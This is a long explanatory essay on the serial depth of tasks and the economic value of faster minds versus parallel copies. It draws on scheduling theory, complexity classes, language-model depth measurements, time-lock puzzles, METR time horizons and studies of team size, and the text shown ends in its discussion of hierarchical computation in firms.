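# Serial depth in valuable work and the economic payoff from faster minds

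## Why a faster mind is not the same as more minds

The serial depth of a task is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. The idea comes from computer science, where depth limits how much a program can gain from extra processors, but it also applies to thinking. A publisher with a hundred novels to proofread can hire a hundred proofreaders and finish in the time one novel takes. A mathematician whose next idea depends on how the last one turned out gains far less from extra colleagues.

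Human brains all run at roughly the same speed, so anyone who wanted more thinking has had to find more people, or better ones. If a mind ran on a computer, engineers could speed it up as well as copy it. The payoff from speeding it up depends on how much valuable work consists of long chains of steps that must be done in order, and on how much the extra speed costs.

### Speed, numbers and quality

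In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways to outdo human thought. A speed superintelligence does "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. It does best on problems that split into parts its members can solve and check separately. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the book, compares the three to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

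Quality is harder to measure than speed or numbers. It isn't obvious what ten times the quality would mean, and a better thinker may change the task itself by finding a route with fewer steps. Speed and numbers leave the steps unchanged, so we can compare how much sooner each would finish the same job. The guide's example is looking up a single fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one.

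Serial speed is the number of dependent thinking steps that one mind completes per unit of clock time, often stated as a multiple of human speed. Parallel copies are minds of the same ability working at the same time.

### A project as steps and arrows

Suppose a family is planning a new kitchen.

| Step | Hours of thinking | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the dimensions from the floor plan | 2 | nothing |
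| List what the family wants | 3 | nothing |
| Draw the layout | 6 | dimensions, list |
| Choose the appliances | 4 | layout |
| Plan the pipes and wiring | 5 | layout |
| Add up the cost and write the order | 2 | appliances, pipes and wiring |

The work is the total time for all the steps, 22 hours. If each step is drawn as a dot, with an arrow to every step that needs its result, the longest route along the arrows is list → layout → pipes and wiring → order, which takes 16 hours. That route is the critical path, and its length is the serial depth, which computer scientists usually call the span. Two people can finish in 16 hours if one reads the floor plan while the other writes the list, and one later handles the appliances while the other handles the pipes and wiring. A third person would have nothing to do. One person thinking at ten times the usual speed would finish in 2.2 hours.

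Tasks that require the same amount of work can differ greatly in depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but a solver can fill many blanks in the easy puzzles independently, while each blank in the hard puzzle depends on others. The paper calls the easy kind of problem "wide" and the hard kind "deep".

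Depth also depends on the method. Someone who adds up a thousand numbers one after another performs a chain of 999 additions. If several people instead add pairs of numbers at the same time, then add pairs of the results, and so on, they can reach the total in ten rounds, still using 999 additions. *Lecture 2 Notes* (Westrick, 2025), from a computer science course at New York University, shows that the total work grows in proportion to the length of the list, while the depth grows only with its logarithm. So even if people now do a task in a long chain of steps, the task may not need one. Determining whether a shortcut exists is harder, and complexity theory studies that question using formal classes of problems.

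A deep task does not always require continuity, meaning that one mind holds the problem without interruption or handover. Clerks keeping a running balance through a year's accounts can change shifts at any line, because everything the next clerk needs is on the page. Someone halfway through a proof may have a dozen hunches that they couldn't convey to a colleague in notes. Handing over the work doesn't shorten the chain of steps in either case, but in the proof it also loses part of the work. A faster mind has a second advantage on tasks like the proof, because it can complete more steps in one stretch of attention.

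### How much copies can do

Write W for the work, D for the depth and P for the number of minds, all at ordinary speed. The best possible finishing time T then obeys

max(W/P, D) ≤ T ≤ W/P + D.

P minds need at least W/P to finish, even if they divide the work perfectly. However many there are, they also need at least D, the time it takes to complete the critical path.

The upper limit comes from a rule that computer scientists call greedy scheduling, in which a free mind always starts a step if one is ready. Lecture slides from MIT (2024) give the proof, which divides the hours into two kinds. In some hours all P minds are busy, and there can be at most W/P of these before the work runs out. In every other hour at least one mind is idle, which means that every ready step is already in progress, so the longest remaining chain gets an hour shorter. That can happen at most D times. As Westrick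 notes, the rule therefore never takes more than twice as long as the best possible schedule.

Where the running time falls between the two limits depends partly on which jobs each processor does and when. Princeton University's *Scheduling Parallel Computations* gives an example with ten equal jobs, a critical path of five, and two processors. The formula allows anything from five time steps to ten. One reasonable-looking schedule takes seven, and choosing different jobs at the fourth step reduces that to six.

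If a project has 1,000 hours of work (W) and 100 hours of depth (D), making everyone ten times faster divides both by ten, which extra copies cannot do.

| Minds | Speed | Hours to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | 1,000 |
| 10 | ordinary | 100 to 200 |
| 100 | ordinary | 100 to 110 |
| unlimited | ordinary | 100 |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 to 11 |
| 1 | 100 times | 10 |

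Suppose a project would take one ordinary mind W hours, and its longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes D hours. Copies can never speed the project up by more than W/D, which we take to be ten here. A hundred ordinary minds and one mind at a hundred times the speed can do the same amount of thinking per hour, but the fast mind finishes this project in about a tenth of the time. More generally, a mind at k times the usual speed needs W/k hours, while k copies need at least that long and usually longer. Even this comparison favors the copies, since it assumes that any mind can take any step and that nobody spends time explaining things to others.

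*Superintelligence 5* also concludes, without the algebra, that a comparable fast mind can do at least as well as a group at anything the group can do. It considers variety as an exception, because a group's members have different knowledge and habits of thought, which can matter more than the hours they put in. It answers that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times. This seems fair for knowledge, which a fast mind has time to read up on, but less convincing for blind spots, which a mind may well keep at any speed.

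### Amdahl's law

An older version of the argument needs only a single fraction. Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, observed that housekeeping, the management of data, accounted for 40% of the instructions that computers executed. Designers of a special-purpose machine might halve that share, he thought, but would hardly cut it to a third. Since housekeeping seemed to be sequential, he put the ceiling on any parallel machine at five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. His paper contains no equations. The formula that now goes by the name of Amdahl's law is this: if a share p of a task's time speeds up k times, the whole task speeds up by

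1/((1−p) + p/k).

With 20% of the time stuck in sequence, p is 0.8, and even an unlimited k gives a factor of five.

The same formula applies to faster minds, but the part that does not speed up is different. With more copies, that part is the chain. Extra speed shortens the chain along with the mind's other work, leaving only the waiting share, which is the part of a task's duration spent waiting for experiments, other people, tools or physical processes. Suppose the 1,000 hours of thinking above also require 100 hours of waiting, with no overlap between the two. One mind at ten times the speed would finish in 200 hours instead of 1,100, a gain of 5.5 times, and no increase in speed could bring the gain above eleven times.

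Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size, but people who get more processors tend to take on bigger problems. In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that on these bigger problems the sequential part can become negligible and large numbers of processors can be very efficient. Similarly, a thousand copies of a mind may finish a thousand separate proofs in the time one copy takes to finish one, even if they can't finish any single proof sooner. Anyone who mainly wants more results, and can wait for each of them, may have little use for a faster mind.

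### Two kinds of mind that could run fast

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes making one by scanning a brain's structure in detail and building software so faithful to it that it behaves in essentially the same way. The software has to reproduce the brain's inner workings as well as its outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an AI model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. A true emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. Nobody is close to emulating a human. The largest brain map so far, which *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski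 and Jain, 2026) announced in September, covers the 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. A human brain has 86 billion, and an emulation needs more than a wiring map. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

Emulations matter here because Sandberg and Bostrom's definition requires a copy to behave like the original but allows it to run faster or slower. In Bostrom's 2014 book, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to 40,000 hours of thought, which is ample for a thesis in pure philosophy, but the extra speed doesn't help when a thesis has to wait for a cell culture to grow.

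A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works serially, producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In each pass, the model runs the text so far through a fixed stack of calculations and adds one new token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. Many of the calculations within a pass happen in parallel, and the number of sequential steps stays the same however hard the question is. Liu and colleagues explain that writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer gives the model a longer chain of steps to work with. Its operator can pay for more speed and for more copies working on the same question at once.

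Tokens per second alone don't measure how fast a model thinks, because the same thought can take more or fewer tokens. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on gwern.net, cites a language model producing 1,500 tokens per second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. That is several hundred times the two or three words per second at which a person talks, but a model may spend thousands of tokens on something a person sees at a glance. The essay also lists ways to express the same thought in fewer tokens, such as terser phrasing and larger vocabularies, and each would make the model finish sooner with no change in tokens per second.

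Clock rates are also a poor guide to how much faster a machine would think. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire at most a hundred times a second. Even at a thousand transistor operations per neural spike, this works out to 10,000 times human speed. The page says the comparison is not a prediction, which is right, because nobody knows how many operations it takes to do the work of one spike. Switching speed may not be the constraint either. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammal-sized brains. A multiple of human speed is meaningful only for a stated task, as the time a person needs divided by the time the machine needs for work of the same standard.

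### What the payoff depends on

Whether speed is worth buying depends on four quantities: depth, the waiting share, the cost of speed and the value of finishing sooner. Depth matters because work without it can be split among copies. If the longest chain of dependent steps in the 1,000-hour project took one hour instead of a hundred, a thousand ordinary minds would finish within two hours. The waiting share limits the gain because a faster mind doesn't shorten the waits. A mind that runs ten times as fast for ten times the hourly price does each step for the same money, so a buyer has little reason to prefer copies. At a hundred times the hourly price, each step costs ten times as much, and the buyer needs a reason to hurry. Finishing sooner may be worth nothing, if nobody will read the report before Monday, or it may account for most of the work's value, as with a vaccine in the first weeks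 of an epidemic.

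## How serial depth is measured

Adding a thousand numbers one at a time takes 999 sequential steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, takes only 10 rounds. Any measure of serial depth has to allow for shortcuts like this that nobody has found yet. Complexity theorists do so by defining depth by the best possible method, which they can rarely identify. People who study human work usually take the method as given and count hours, which are easy to record but don't measure serial depth.

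### Circuits and the classes NC and P

The standard formal measure is circuit depth. A circuit is a network of simple gates with no loops, in which each gate computes a new bit from one or two others. The number of gates corresponds to the work. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the running time if every gate has its own processor. A problem's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that solves it. Without the size limit, every problem would be shallow, because a circuit could contain a table of the right answers. For inputs of 300 bits, the table would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

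Whether a number of steps or processors is reasonable depends on how it grows with the length of the input, n. The class P contains the problems that a single processor can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class NC contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve much faster, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors bounded by a fixed power of n. Every problem in NC is also in P, since one processor can do the work of many by carrying out their steps one after another.

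Sorting is in NC. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes a method that assigns one processor to each pair of items. With 1,000 items, a million processors make all the comparisons at once. About ten rounds of addition then count how many items rank below each one, which gives its place in the order. A good method on one processor needs roughly 10,000 comparisons, one after another. The parallel method is nearly a thousand times shallower, but it does at least a hundred times the work. Better parallel sorting methods do much less extra work, though reducing depth often requires some.

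Liu and Preechakul's group, whose Sudoku example illustrated wide and deep problems, uses a class called TC. Its circuits may also contain majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. TC as a whole contains the same problems as NC. Its lowest level, TC⁰, matters for language models and contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve however long the input gets.

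### Why theorists believe in inherently serial problems

A problem is inherently serial if it is in P but not in NC. The main candidate is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit from its inputs. The obvious method evaluates each gate after the gates that feed it.

Evaluating a circuit is at least as hard to parallelise as any other problem in P. Computers are made of gates, so any computation of reasonable length can be unrolled into a circuit of reasonable size, and the unrolling parallelises well. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Problems in P with this property are called P-complete. To show that another problem in P is P-complete, a theorist finds a fast parallel way to rewrite any circuit as a case of it. A 1995 catalogue by Greenlaw and colleagues lists about 140 such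 problems, or closer to 500 with variations.

Either all of these problems are inherently serial or none of them is, and nobody has proved which. The main evidence for "all" is that attempts to parallelise them have failed. The best general methods that Greenlaw and colleagues report reduce T steps to about T/log T or √T, depending on the kind of parallel machine, and the number of processors they need grows exponentially. Fast methods are known only for restricted kinds of computation, such as those that use very little memory. In 1995, compilers that automatically parallelised ordinary programs usually sped them up by a factor of five to ten, and rarely by as much as fifty. A fast method for the circuit value problem seems very unlikely, because it would make it possible to run any program in a tiny fraction of its usual steps without knowing what the program was for.

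A P-complete problem can still gain greatly from extra processors, even though it is labelled "inherently serial". P-completeness is evidence only against a parallel running time bounded by a power of log n. Take a circuit of a million gates arranged in a square, with a thousand levels of a thousand gates each. A thousand processors can evaluate it one level at a time, in a thousand rounds instead of a million steps. Greenlaw and colleagues describe work by Anne Condon showing that evaluating square circuits is P-complete, and that a substantially better method than this one would imply large speed-ups for every problem in P. For inputs of practical size, √n steps may even be fewer than NC allows. For example, (log n)⁴ stays larger than √n until n reaches about 13 trillion.

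### Logical depth

Circuit depth describes a problem. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure for a finished object, such as a string of digits or a DNA molecule. An object's logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible.

A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest description is the list itself, which is quick to print. The final state of a long simulation may be deep, because its short description (the rules and the starting point) takes a long time to run. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) restates the formal definition, in which an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less time than d could be made at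 least s bits shorter. Any such quick explanation of the object therefore contains at least s bits of ad hoc assumptions.

Bennett derives a "slow growth law" from this definition. A fast process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, though one that involves chance may do so with low probability. Copying hardly changes depth, so a flask of bacteria is about as deep as the one bacterium that seeded it, whose DNA already contains the long history.

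The idea suits products such as proofs and designs, which can be short and still take a great deal of thought to reach. It has two drawbacks as a measure of serial depth. The first is that run time on an ordinary computer counts all the steps, so the answers to a thousand unrelated calculations would count as the work of all thousand, although a thousand machines could have produced them at the same time. Bennett allows for measures that account for parallelism, which would help. The second drawback is permanent. With enough effort someone can prove that an object is deep, but proving that one is shallow would require solving the halting problem, which no program can do.

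### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues apply the theory of parallel computation to machine learning. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. They propose that four kinds of problem are inherently serial.

The simplest kind of problem is predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours. In Rule 110, eight rules determine each new row from the one above. This automaton can imitate any computer, so a general shortcut to a distant row would be a shortcut for computation in general. The second kind is predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, which is included because billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can also be arranged to compute anything. The third kind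 is sequential decision-making, where each action changes the situation in which the next one is taken. The paper constructs decision problems of this kind and proves that even approximately optimal choices in them require serial computation.

The argument for the last item, answering mathematical questions, is looser. A school problem can be drawn as a graph of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and evaluating such graphs is P-complete in general. But the graph for a typical school problem is only a few steps deep, whereas the theory concerns graphs that grow without limit.

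The hypothesis matters for language models because one pass through a model has a fixed number of layers. Suppose someone shuffles five cards n times, describes each shuffle and asks for the final order. The shuffles can be combined in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so a thousand of them need about ten rounds. The problem is fairly shallow, but the number of rounds still grows with n, and theorists suspect that no fixed number of layers is enough for every n. A model with too few layers could memorise the answers instead, but five cards have 120 possible shuffles, so the table would need 120ⁿ entries.

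Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit, because the model can record the order after each shuffle and use it in the next pass. Liu and colleagues count the sequential steps for a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. The model takes 96 steps to process the whole text at once during training, and 3,145,728 steps to write the same text one token at a time.

More rounds do not always add depth. Diffusion models appear to work serially, since they start with noise and refine it repeatedly into a picture or text. But Liu and colleagues prove that if the refining network is in TC⁰ and the output size stays fixed, even an unlimited number of rounds cannot solve a problem outside TC⁰.

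The paper describes three limits of its theory. The theory depends entirely on the unproved assumption that P contains problems outside TC. It also concerns the worst case, so a parallel method might handle most of the examples that arise in practice. Finally, an approximate answer may be good enough and require much less serial depth.

In an example from the 1995 catalogue, serial depth depends on which answer is required. A host goes down an ordered list of possible guests and invites each one who gets on with everybody invited so far. Predicting whether a particular person gets an invitation is P-complete, because it may depend on a long chain of earlier decisions. If the host will accept any compatible group to which nobody else could be added, the problem is in NC. The ordered procedure also produces such a group, so the depth comes from requiring that procedure's result. In the same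 catalogue, accepting an approximate answer makes some problems easier to parallelise but not others. A parallel method can pack items using at most about 11/9 of the smallest possible number of bins. But even a very rough estimate of how many guests the ordered procedure invites is as hard to parallelise as the exact number.

For problems harder than those in P, the amount of work may matter more than the depth. Trying every combination of a lock, for example, takes an enormous number of attempts, but each is short and independent of the rest. Sudoku is probably another such problem. When the grid can be any size, Sudoku is NP-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. It still illustrates how steps can depend on each other, but it is a poor example of an inherently serial problem.

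### Counting the steps between tokens

Researchers can directly count the dependent calculations in a particular language model. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that does not pass through something a person could read, such as a token.

Serial depth can be counted by hand for a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function (two steps in sequence). In the second layer, each unit multiplies four values at once (one step), adds them in pairs (two steps) and applies the function again (one step). The output needs one multiplication and two rounds of addition (three steps). The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The same procedure gives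 upper bounds of 4,490 for the version of Google's Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. These are upper bounds because a shallower circuit might compute the same thing.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refined the count in November. They specified more exactly what qualifies as a readable step: written reasoning still counts, for example, even if ordinary training has garbled it. They also allowed a single operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers. For a standard model with L layers, internal width d and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

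L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens comes out at 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles that, while doubling the width adds only 240. This fits the finding of Sheffield and colleagues that depth in open models closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They know of no open model reasoning in written steps that exceeds 17,000.

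If the 60-layer model writes 10,000 tokens, its longest possible chain has around 52 million operations, and nearly all of that length comes from writing the tokens. But each operation is a piece of arithmetic, not a thought, and the count doesn't measure how much of the chain the model uses. Small components can also distort the count. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their definition, because the long chain comes from calculations that make up very little of the model's work.

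### Depth made to order

Cryptographers create serial depth on purpose. In 1996 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which keep a message secret until someone has performed a set number of steps in order. The solver squares a number a, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number N, then does the same to the remainder, for t squarings in all. The answer is a^(2^t) mod N. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows how to skip ahead without the prime factors of N. The puzzle's creator, who chose those factors, can use them to shrink the exponent and get the answer almost at once.

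Rivest published a puzzle of this kind, LCS35, in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required almost 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take about 35 years, even for someone who kept upgrading to faster computers. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, finished in April 2019 after about three and a half years on one core of an ordinary desktop processor. Using more desktops would not have helped him. At the time, another team was close to finishing the same calculation in about two months, using a chip configured to square numbers quickly, which was about twenty times as fast.

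Verifiable delay functions, which Dan Boneh and three co-authors defined in 2018, take a set number of steps, done in order, to compute, but anyone can quickly confirm the answer using a short proof. In a public lottery where the winning number depends on contributions from many people, the last contributor could try out different contributions and submit the one that wins. A delay function prevents this by making the result take an hour to compute when entries close in a minute. The cryptocurrency Chia uses one to keep time between blocks of transactions.

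No one has proved that repeated squaring must be done serially either, though the LCS35 puzzle was public for twenty years without anyone publishing a shortcut. These inventions show that people can create serial depth deliberately and will pay for it when they want a guaranteed delay. Most customers want less delay, so the puzzles are a poor guide to how much serial depth ordinary valuable work has.

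### Hours measure work

The most common measure for human tasks is the time a person takes. This is also the basis of the time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress published by the research nonprofit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of human expert time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The hours measure the task's difficulty, not how long the AI system takes.

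Suppose a company has two jobs that would each take one person 40 hours. One is to check 78 supplier contracts for a risky clause, at half an hour each, and then spend an hour writing up the results. The other is to find a fault in a control program through 20 two-hour rounds of analysis, each based on the results of the one before. No round involves any waiting.

| Who does the job | Contracts (hours) | Fault (hours) |
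|---|---|---|
| One person | 40 | 40 |
| 20 people | 3 | 40 |
| Unlimited people | 1.5 | 40 |
| One mind at 20 times the speed | 2 | 2 |

Both jobs contain 40 hours of work, but the contracts have a serial depth of an hour and a half and the fault has a serial depth of 40 hours. An economic model that ranks tasks by hours would treat them as equally complex, leaving out the difference in depth that matters to a buyer choosing between speed and more copies.

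METR excludes the clearest cases of wide work. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. The contracts would therefore count as a half-hour task. But plenty of work is partly serial and partly parallel. A program might need five hours of design, then six modules that take five hours each, then five hours to fit them together. This is 40 hours of coherent work, but its depth is 15 hours because the modules can be written in parallel. Depth also depends on who does the task. METR finds that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go where a person would iterate.

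The latest horizons are close to the length of these examples. METR's earlier tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and says horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse when success was a matter of judgment. They also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

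Human completion time is an uneven measure even of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to thirty minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. The human times are also uncertain. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92. The rapid growth in horizons is well supported and shows that models can complete larger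 pieces of connected work, but it doesn't show how much of that work has to happen in order.

### Critical paths and Wood's three kinds of complexity

Since the late 1950s, project planners have measured the longest chain directly by working out critical paths like the one in the kitchen plan. A critical path comes closer to serial depth than any count of hours, but it can include time that belongs to the waiting share, such as the week in which a builder's concrete hardens, and this has to be subtracted. The path also depends on how finely the planner divides the work. The kitchen plan shows drawing the layout as a single six-hour step, although two designers might be able to share it. The remaining length is best read as an upper limit on depth, because it is how long the sequence takes if people do the task the way the plan says.

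In 1986, the organisational behaviour researcher Robert Wood divided task complexity into three parts. Component complexity depends on how many distinct actions a task requires and how many pieces of information a person must take in to perform them. Coordinative complexity concerns how the actions relate to one another, including their timing and order. Dynamic complexity reflects how much those relationships change during the task. Preparing a tax return from a full folder of receipts has many components and a stable order. Directing ambulances after an earthquake is dynamic, because a road that was open for the first trip may be closed for the second.

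Coordinative complexity is the part closest to serial depth, and Wood measures it partly by counting the links between actions that must happen in a set order. That count differs from the length of the longest chain. Ten actions in a line have nine direct links, and so do nine independent actions that all feed into a tenth, but the line is ten actions deep and the other arrangement is two. Dynamic complexity may add depth that doesn't appear in any advance plan, since a dispatcher can't choose the next route before hearing what happened on the last one. It may also add waiting time if the news takes an hour to arrive.

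### A test case: linear programming

Linear programming shows that a prediction about the value of speed can be badly wrong if it is based only on a complexity class. Linear programming means choosing quantities to maximize profit or minimize cost within limits, when the profit or cost and the limits are all weighted sums of the quantities. Refineries use it to decide which crude oils to blend, and airlines use it in assigning crews.

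Linear programming is P-complete, and according to Greenlaw and colleagues, even some ways of approximating the best answer are equally hard to parallelise. Parallel hardware can still help a refinery solve its linear programs, so P-completeness alone doesn't justify paying a large premium for the fastest single processor. Companies routinely solve problems with millions of variables. Interior-point methods, a widely used family of techniques, typically need fewer than a hundred rounds, and the number rises only slowly with the size of the problem. Most of each round goes into solving a system of linear equations, which is in NC. Newer methods designed for graphics chips often need thousands of rounds, but each round takes little computation and is highly parallel.

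This is consistent with the theory. The upper bound on the number of rounds an interior-point method needs grows with about the square root of the problem's size, which is too fast for NC but slow enough for the method to be very useful. Ordinary business problems are also usually much easier than the worst case. To find out what a faster processor is worth, a refinery needs to know how many rounds its own problems take, how long each round lasts and how much of that time more processors could save. It can learn all of this by timing last month's problems.

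## Dividing thinking among many people, or giving it to one fast mind

The limits on how quickly a team can finish leave out the time its members spend explaining things to each other, and bigger teams have more explaining to do. A single fast mind avoids most of this explaining, so it can be worth having even for work that a team could in principle divide.

### Brooks's law

In the 1960s, Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's large computers. The law he drew from this experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without talking to each other, as they can when picking cotton.

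In his example, three people have four months to do a job of 12 person-months. They take two months to reach the point they should have reached after one. If the manager underestimated only that first part, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager hires two more people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two carry on. That leaves seven person-months of work for five people to do in the last month.

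On these figures the bigger team still finishes sooner, in 1.4 more months instead of the two the original three people would need. The law holds only if growing the team creates more than three extra person-months of work. Brooks thought redividing the job, losing some finished work and testing for longer could add about that much. In the 1995 edition he reported a simulation study by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, who concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always make it later.

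Copies of a trained mind would do better than new hires. If the manager could copy two members of the team after the second month, nobody would need training, and five people would finish the nine person-months of work in 1.8 months, just inside the deadline. They would still have to redivide the job and keep each other informed once they began working on different parts.

A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three people, 45 for ten and 1,225 for fifty. Suppose every pair needs half an hour a week to coordinate. In a 40-hour week, each member of a ten-person team then has 35.5 hours left for work. The team's total output peaks at about 40 people, who together do as much work as about 20 people who don't need to coordinate. At 81 people, nobody has any time left for work. Sensible managers avoid this by dividing a project into parts that people can work on without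 knowing much about the other parts, so the number of pairs is best read as a worst case, not a forecast.

Brooks's remedy was the "surgical team", in which one programmer designs and writes the software and nine others support that person. One person then does most of the thinking, but the work is slow. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. Brooks imagined ten people, each seven times as productive as an ordinary programmer, and assumed that the smaller team's reduced need for communication would multiply their productivity by another seven. They would still have needed ten years, and by then customers might not have wanted the product. The same ten people thinking ten times as fast could have finished in one year, if their computers had kept up.

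### Output per person in bigger software teams

Open-source projects keep public records of who changed which line of code, so researchers can compare a team's size with its output. Two groups at ETH Zurich did this in the 2010s. Didier Sornette's group found that output grew faster than team size in most of its 164 projects, while Ingo Scholtes's group found that it grew more slowly in all 58 of its own. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, attributed the disagreement to the choice of projects, because Scholtes's group had picked only those with more than 50 contributors.

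Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested that explanation by applying each group's method to the other's projects. Sornette's method found faster-than-proportional growth in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, and Scholtes's method found slower-than-proportional growth in 130 of 159 of Sornette's. The disagreement therefore came more from the methods than from the projects. Sornette's group had apparently dropped statistically weak results, which tended to be the ones showing little growth. Scholtes's method was skewed because founders often write code privately and upload it when the project opens, which makes small early teams look very productive. Correcting both problems and pooling the projects closed about half of the gap.

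*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues, 2022) used a more balanced sample of 201 projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. For a given pattern of collaboration, output per person was 22% to 30% lower when the team was twice as large. *Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on ten projects with four data-extraction tools, and output per person fell with team size under all four. This was a demanding check, since only one of the four tools reproduced another published result, a link between newcomers' activity and bugs.

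If output per person falls by 22% to 30% when a team doubles in size, the larger team produces 40% to 56% more in total. A project would need roughly three to four times as many people to double its output, whereas a team that thought and typed twice as fast would double its output without growing. Economists use the exponent λ to describe the same kind of shortfall among researchers.

These figures probably overstate the cost of communication. Someone who corrects a single spelling mistake counts as a full team member, and large projects attract many such people. Large, mature programs may also need fewer changes, whoever works on them. The amount of code changed is only a rough measure of value. None of these comparisons tests what happens when a manager adds people to a late project. Lavazza and colleagues mostly found no clear economies or diseconomies of scale in data on commercial software,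 which Gut and Goldman also review.

A team's productivity seems to depend on how it divides the work as well as on its size. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Productivity was higher where a few developers did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally, an arrangement much like Brooks's surgical team.

### Firms as networks of slow processors

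Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, gave a more general model of splitting thinking among people. He treated managers as processors that can handle only so much information at a time, and judged an organisation by how many managers it uses and how long it takes to turn information into a decision.

One person needs 999 steps to add up 1,000 sales reports. A group of people who add in parallel and pass their subtotals up a tree needs at least ten rounds, and can finish in ten only if reading a colleague's subtotal takes no extra time. Van Zandt (1994) explains in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* that Radner counted this reading as a step, so dividing the work shortens the delay but adds to the total amount of work.

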